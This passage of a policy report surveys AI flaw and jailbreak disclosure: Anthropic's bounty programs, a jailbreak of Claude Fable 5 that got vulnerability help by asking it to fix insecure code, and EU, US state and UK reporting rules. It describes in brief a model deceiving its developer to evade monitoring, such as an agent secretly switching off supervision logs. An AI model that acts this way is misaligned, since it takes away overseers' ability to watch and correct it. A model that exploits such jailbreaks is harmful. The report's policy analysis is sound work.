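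Anthropic's ban on disclosing jailbreaks, even after they were fixed, was easier to defend for its May 2025 bounty because that bounty tested safeguards the company had not yet released.

The agreements may also stop testers from warning a second company whose models have the same weakness, and testers have to sign them before they know what they will find. An exception for such warnings would benefit both companies, since each would hear about jailbreaks that the other's testers had found.

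### Fable 5 and the cyber jailbreak program

Anthropic treats jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks very differently, and it changed its approach after a dispute with the US government.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It also released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, but only to selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government had not ordered a complete shutdown, although some later accounts say it did.

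The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, they also got it to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

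Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the report, but one outside expert who read it agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and said Anthropic wasn't paying her, described the jailbreak to The Atlantic (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable had refused to review some deliberately insecure code for security problems, but complied when asked to fix it. Moussouris called this "the model working as intended" for defenders.

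Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the announcement of June 30, Anthropic also introduced a program on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, its terms differ from those of the weapons bounty in almost every way:

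| | Weapons jailbreaks | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Testers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Payment | Yes | No |
| NDA | Yes | No |
| Publication | Only with express consent, even after a fix | Once the researcher and Anthropic have agreed on timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed |

The program came with a draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Anthropic proposes to score each one on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Reviewers may raise the resulting level but not lower it. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get, it rates 0 whatever the other scores would have been.

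Amazon's finding would probably rate 0, going by Anthropic's account of its tests. Anthropic had just lost its newest model for over two weeks, so it had good reason to want a scale that would rate such a finding low. But the principle is sound, and the public can at least see and dispute the criteria. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe software vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover it just before then would have been serious. Today the same output would rate 0, because every vulnerability scanner can detect it.

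The program is still narrow, since it covers one kind of harm and began with one model. It pays nothing to a researcher who spends weeks on a jailbreak.

### Did the proposals cause these changes?

The 2025 proposal may have influenced OpenAI. A year after Longpre and Appel called for bounties for flaws beyond security, OpenAI launched such a program, having sent two people to the FLARE-AI consultation in between. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention the proposal, and the program's scope suggests another motive. OpenAI was selling agents that could act on a user's behalf, and text written by an outsider could hijack them.

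Piao and colleagues' figures show no obvious jump in policy changes after March 2025. At least 20 companies made AI-related changes to their policies in 2024, and more than 15 did so in about the first eight months of 2025, roughly the same pace. Many had therefore begun before the proposal appeared. However, the data end too early to capture a slow response, and some of the 2024 changes came after Cattell and Ghosh had proposed Coordinated Flaw Disclosure.

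A company's involvement in the proposals doesn't reliably predict whether it adopts them. People from Google and Microsoft helped write the 2025 paper, but Google excluded content problems from the bounty it launched seven months later. None of the paper's authors were affiliated with OpenAI or Anthropic, yet those are the two developers that Barton-Cooper and Gleave credit with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta commented on the FLARE-AI form in 2025, but their advice doesn't commit the companies to accept it.

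The case that government pressure led to changes is stronger, at least for Anthropic's cyber program. Anthropic announced the program 18 days after the export controls, in the same post that announced their end. The company said the affair had shown the need for a consistent way to assess jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outside pressure, not the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic is open about cyber jailbreaks and secretive about biological ones.

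That explains the program's timing better than its terms. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the government asked for a program without NDAs. Security researchers are used to publishing vulnerabilities once there is a fix, and Anthropic cites their view that defenders gain more from disclosure than attackers do. Biology has no comparable tradition, and a laboratory can't protect people against a new pathogen in 90 days the way a company can patch software. So Anthropic may have created the program because of the government but taken the program's terms from software security, as the flaw-reporting proposals also did.

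Governments also had some influence before Fable 5. Three of the nine active supporters told researchers in their policies that they followed frameworks such as the Voluntary AI Commitments and the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, both of which governments had promoted.

The proposals could still have influenced developers without leaving a public trace, for instance by giving staff a ready-made plan when their managers wanted one. It would be clearer evidence of influence if a developer adopted the 2025 report template or the legal wording that Longpre and Appel offered for safe harbors. The announcements of OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber program mention neither.

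## How far have governments adopted flaw reporting?

Governments have mostly built on two older kinds of reporting, which cover security vulnerabilities and harm that has already happened. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United States and Britain do not require AI developers to accept reports of flaws in general, or to tell anyone about every flaw they know of. A few rules cover bad behavior before it hurts anyone, but each applies only to a narrow case.

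| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Can outsiders report? | Binding? | Covers flaws before harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No route in the article | Yes, since August 2025 | No |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Companies that sign it | Serious incident, including a major security breach | 2 to 15 days | Yes, where a channel exists | Voluntary | Partly, through near misses |
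| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | Only by complaining that a company broke the Act | Yes, but with little effect before December 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 (2026 version) | A company whose system someone else turns into a high-risk one | Known limitations and failure modes | None | No | From December 2027 | Yes, but only to the new provider |
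| California's SB 53 | Developers of very large models | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | Only some deception by models |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers | Safety incident | 72 hours | Unclear | From January 2027 | Probably much as in California |
| US playbook and AI Action Plan (2025) | Companies and agencies | Security vulnerability or incident | None | Through existing security channels | No | No |
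| US and allied guide (July 2026) | Anyone who finds a weakness | Exploitable vulnerability | Negotiable | Yes | No | No |
| UK code and ETSI EN 304 223 | Anyone who finds a weakness | Security vulnerability | None | Yes | No | No |

### The EU's serious-incident rules

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the EU's label for the most powerful ones. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, they must track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers have until August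 2027 to comply for models they released before August 2025.

The European Commission's *Article 73* applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software and some medical devices. They must report an incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

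Both duties depend on harm. The Act, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

This leaves out flaws like the one the pharmacist reported in HomeHelp. EU law is relevant because HomeHelp's users include parents in Ireland. Suppose the app runs on a model that Article 55 covers. Seven wrong doses in 20 test chats would not be a serious incident, because nobody took the medicine. If a child then swallowed a tablespoon of syrup and became seriously ill, the model's developer would have to report it, since indirect harm counts. The pharmacist could have warned HomeHelp weeks earlier, but that warning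 would not have started any legal deadline.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an "early warning system" that will help authorities notice harmful patterns. Because reports are made after an incident, they can help warn others about a harm but not the first people harmed.

Article 73 does address one problem researchers face when reporting flaws. A provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. If the same rule applied to flaw reports, HomeHelp could not update its chatbot, rerun the pharmacist's questions and then reply that it could not reproduce the mistake.

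### What the Code of Practice adds

Developers can voluntarily sign the 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR's *Frontier AI regulations*. Meta declined to sign, and companies that don't sign have to show the European Commission in some other way that they comply.

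The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
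- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

A suspicion is enough if it is reasonably likely to be right. Signatories then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include the inputs that led to the harmful output and any safeguards that failed, which is much closer to what an engineer needs than the OECD's incident format.

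The five-day category goes beyond the four kinds of harm in the Act because it also covers cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the developer's systems, even if no one is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 seems to belong in this category, because it was a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release. A company whose model attacked someone during a pre-release test could therefore argue that the Act does not apply. The Commission could answer that the company promised more when it signed the Code, which asks for reports "along the entire model lifecycle".

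If a signatory has already reported a serious incident, its later reports should include patterns in near misses that seem connected to the incident. More importantly, a near miss can oblige a signatory to revise its Model Report, the document in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable.

This lets a regulator learn of some flaws indirectly before anyone is harmed. Suppose a company justified releasing a model by showing that it refuses to help with biological weapons, and an outsider then reports a jailbreak that defeats the refusals on almost any question. If the jailbreak seriously undermines the company's argument, the company must update its report and give the AI Office access within five business days of approving the updated report. But the company decides whether its argument still holds, and it need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount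 of time". The Code also concerns large-scale dangers, so a minor error, such as a chatbot confusing two spoons, would rarely qualify.

The Code calls for signatories to tell users and other third parties about direct reporting channels only "if available", and only for serious incidents, so a company with no channel could plausibly claim to comply. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a stronger requirement, that signatories must enable these people to report incidents "through clear channels". The Code also requires signatories to look for incidents in news stories, research papers, incident databases and social media posts, so a report that appears in one of those may still be noticed.

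The Code's terms for outside evaluators are more generous. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models after release, and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for good-faith testing or for publishing the results. Evaluators have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company can't normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. Anthropic's public bounty policy sets no such limit and does not mention account bans, so on paper Anthropic has promised the EU more than it offers the general public. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and an ordinary customer who finds a flaw by chance gets none of these protections.

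On November 4, 2025, the European Commission issued a form for reporting serious incidents under Article 55 of the EU AI Act (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, 2025). The Commission says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*), which partly answers companies' fear that reports create liability.

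### What the EU changed in 2026

By the end of 2025, Article 55, the Code and the reporting form were in place, and Article 73 was due to start in August 2026. An EU amendment to the Act, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on July 27, 2026. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

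Article 73's duty to report formally began on August 2, 2026. The amended dates in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delay only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. But the delayed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is hard to see whom the duty binds before December 2027. Even after that, the rules will mostly not apply to systems already on the market unless someone significantly changes their design.

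The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most systems in which one company built both the model and the product. Providers of high-risk systems in this group will report incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The Office can open an investigation after a complaint from the public. A complaint is a poor substitute for a flaw report because it has to allege that a company broke the Act. The two could overlap, however, for a biased hiring system.

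Two less noticed changes come closer to flaw reporting than anything in Article 73. Under the first, when a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider will have to tell it about "known limitations and failure modes". Suppose a recruiter converts a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants, and the chatbot's developer has a report that the chatbot marks down women. The developer would have to tell the recruiter before the recruiter rejected anyone. The developer could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not adapt the chatbot for high-risk uses, and cautious developers will probably do so.

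The second is the ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It began to apply on December 2, 2026. A system made for another purpose can fall under the ban if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks adequate safeguards, which must include ways to correct "observed or reported misuse".

A provider of an image generator therefore takes a legal risk if it ignores a report that a simple prompt undresses people in photographs. For this one kind of output, whether a developer may sell its product under EU law depends partly on how it responds to reports, although the law doesn't require it to set up a reporting channel.

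### Advice and abandoned bills in Washington

The US government has no comparable rule. Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training plans and test results, and that requirement ended in January 2025.

Two bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have gone further than anything in force today. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have updated the national vulnerability catalogs to cover AI and created a voluntary database of AI security and safety incidents, including near misses. A House bill, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have directed NIST to add AI vulnerabilities to its database and consider voluntary incident reporting. The House science committee approved it, but both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

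NIST came closer to the flaw proposals in its draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models, published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025. The first draft encouraged developers to offer safe harbor to outside safety researchers, which would cover people who make a model misbehave without breaking into anything. But the guidance is voluntary, and it concerns dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks, so it does not cover people who find a model giving biased or careless advice.

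Federal documents in 2025 again focused on security. In January, CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which explains how companies can voluntarily tell the agency and one another about AI-related security incidents and vulnerabilities. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan favored using existing channels for AI vulnerabilities and recommended adding AI to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents.

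Longpre and colleagues cite both the Action Plan and Article 73 as frameworks "beginning to mandate incident reporting". That is true of Article 73, but the plan only lists actions for agencies and imposes no duty on developers.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 basic calculations. According to METR, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue face stricter rules.

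These developers have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert the relevant authority. The law lists four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and people die or are injured
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm
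- a developer loses control of a model, and people die or are injured

Under the fourth, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The duty applies even if no one is harmed. For example, if a coding agent doing routine work at an AI company secretly switched off the logs that staff used to supervise it, the company might have to report it. This is the clearest case in US law of a duty to report how a model behaves.

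The law makes an exception for deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to produce it. Without this exception, companies would have to report routine test results, and the state office would soon have more reports than it could read. But deliberate testing is also how researchers are most likely to discover that a model deceives people. A company may therefore have to report deception within 15 days if it comes across it by accident, but may not have to report it at all if it was testing for it.

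The state office must also accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public. Ordinary users will rarely see a model deceiving its developer, so this route will probably matter more to employees, whom the law protects if they report serious dangers. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose for one child is far below that, so the pharmacist could not use this route.

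New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline suits thefts and attacks better than strange model behavior, which can take longer to confirm.

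### Britain and the European standard

Britain has relied on voluntary guidance. In January 2025, it published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which covers both proprietary and open-source models. Under the code, developers and the companies that operate AI systems should publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. The European standards body ETSI used the code as the basis for EN 304 223, a standard it finalized around the end of 2025.

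Companies that follow the standard have to give outsiders a way to report weaknesses, which would be an improvement for the 36% of AI companies that Piao and colleagues found had no such channel. But the standard concerns cybersecurity, so it would cover attacks such as poisoning a model's training data or using hidden text to take over an agent. A company could meet it in full without giving people a way to report that its model gives worse advice to women.

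In September 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute published a joint blog post on adapting vulnerability disclosure to "safeguard bypasses", their term for jailbreaks and similar tricks. They thought lessons from software could help and discussed how to run a good bounty or disclosure program for bypasses, but neither body can make developers follow the advice.

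The AI Security Institute has probably had more effect by finding flaws than by writing about them. It tests developers' models before and after release, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described fixing weaknesses that the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, had reported privately. This arrangement works because the companies gave the institutes special access and assigned staff to work with them. It shows that developers can handle outside reports, at least from a few government testers, but it does not help independent researchers get the same attention.

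### Does the July 2026 guide cover model behavior?

On July 15, 2026, CISA and its partners published a guide to disclosure programs. It covers exploitable weaknesses in software, hardware or configuration and does not mention AI. For borderline cases, it refers companies to the CVE Program's rules, which exclude most jailbreaks. In its own announcement, NSA (2026) encourages companies to adapt their programs to "emerging challenges and technologies", but does not mention AI either.

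The guide is for software manufacturers and online services, so its audience still includes AI companies. An AI company could use it for a chatbot that leaked one customer's files to another. To use it for a chatbot that invented case law or flattered users, the company itself would have to widen the definition.

If a company did that, much of the advice would suit AI flaws, though some of it conflicts with what AI companies do now. CISA and its partners advise against nondisclosure agreements and other blanket limits on publication, but OpenAI requires nondisclosure agreements for its biology bounty. They suggest accepting anonymous reports, but most of the forms that Longpre and colleagues surveyed don't allow them. They also recommend keeping vulnerability reports away from customer support, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. Google's feedback buttons, its main route for reporting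 content problems, have much the same weakness.

The guide includes sample wording for a safe harbor. A company that adopted it would promise not to sue researchers and, if someone else sued them, to say publicly that the research was authorized. Extending the wording to AI flaws might only require changing "security research" to "security and safety research" and listing the tests that remain off limits.

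### Did the flaw proposals influence governments?

The proposals had no visible influence on the July 2026 guide. Its acknowledgments list five organizations, all from the security industry, and it cites software standards, earlier official guidance and an EU law on digital products. Someone from CISA had commented on FLARE-AI a year earlier, so the agency knew about the idea. Longpre and colleagues also consulted two people from the OECD, but the officials were advising the researchers, not the reverse.

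Researchers' proposals could plausibly have influenced the EU's Code, but this is harder to judge because the published text doesn't establish it. The Code's promise not to retaliate against evaluators closely resembles what Longpre and other researchers had been requesting since an open letter in March 2024, and signatories accepted it four months after the 2025 proposal came out. Rishi Bommasani, who worked on that proposal and on FLARE-AI, was vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code's transparency chapter. However, the promise is in a different chapter, and the Code's commitments cite only the AI Act as their basis.

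The best evidence comes from California, where Governor Newsom commissioned a report on policy for advanced AI that a group of academics completed in June 2025. Bommasani was one of its lead writers, and Ruth Appel, Longpre's co-author on the 2025 proposal, contributed. The report recommended a system for reporting harmful events and legal protection for outside researchers who test models. SB 53 drew on the report and created the reporting system, but its legal protections cover only employees, not outside researchers.

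The US government has come closest to adopting flaw reporting through CERT/CC, which is part of a research center that the Defense Department sponsors. No law required CERT/CC to accept FLARE-AI reports or publish notes on jailbreaks, and it still handles only security problems.
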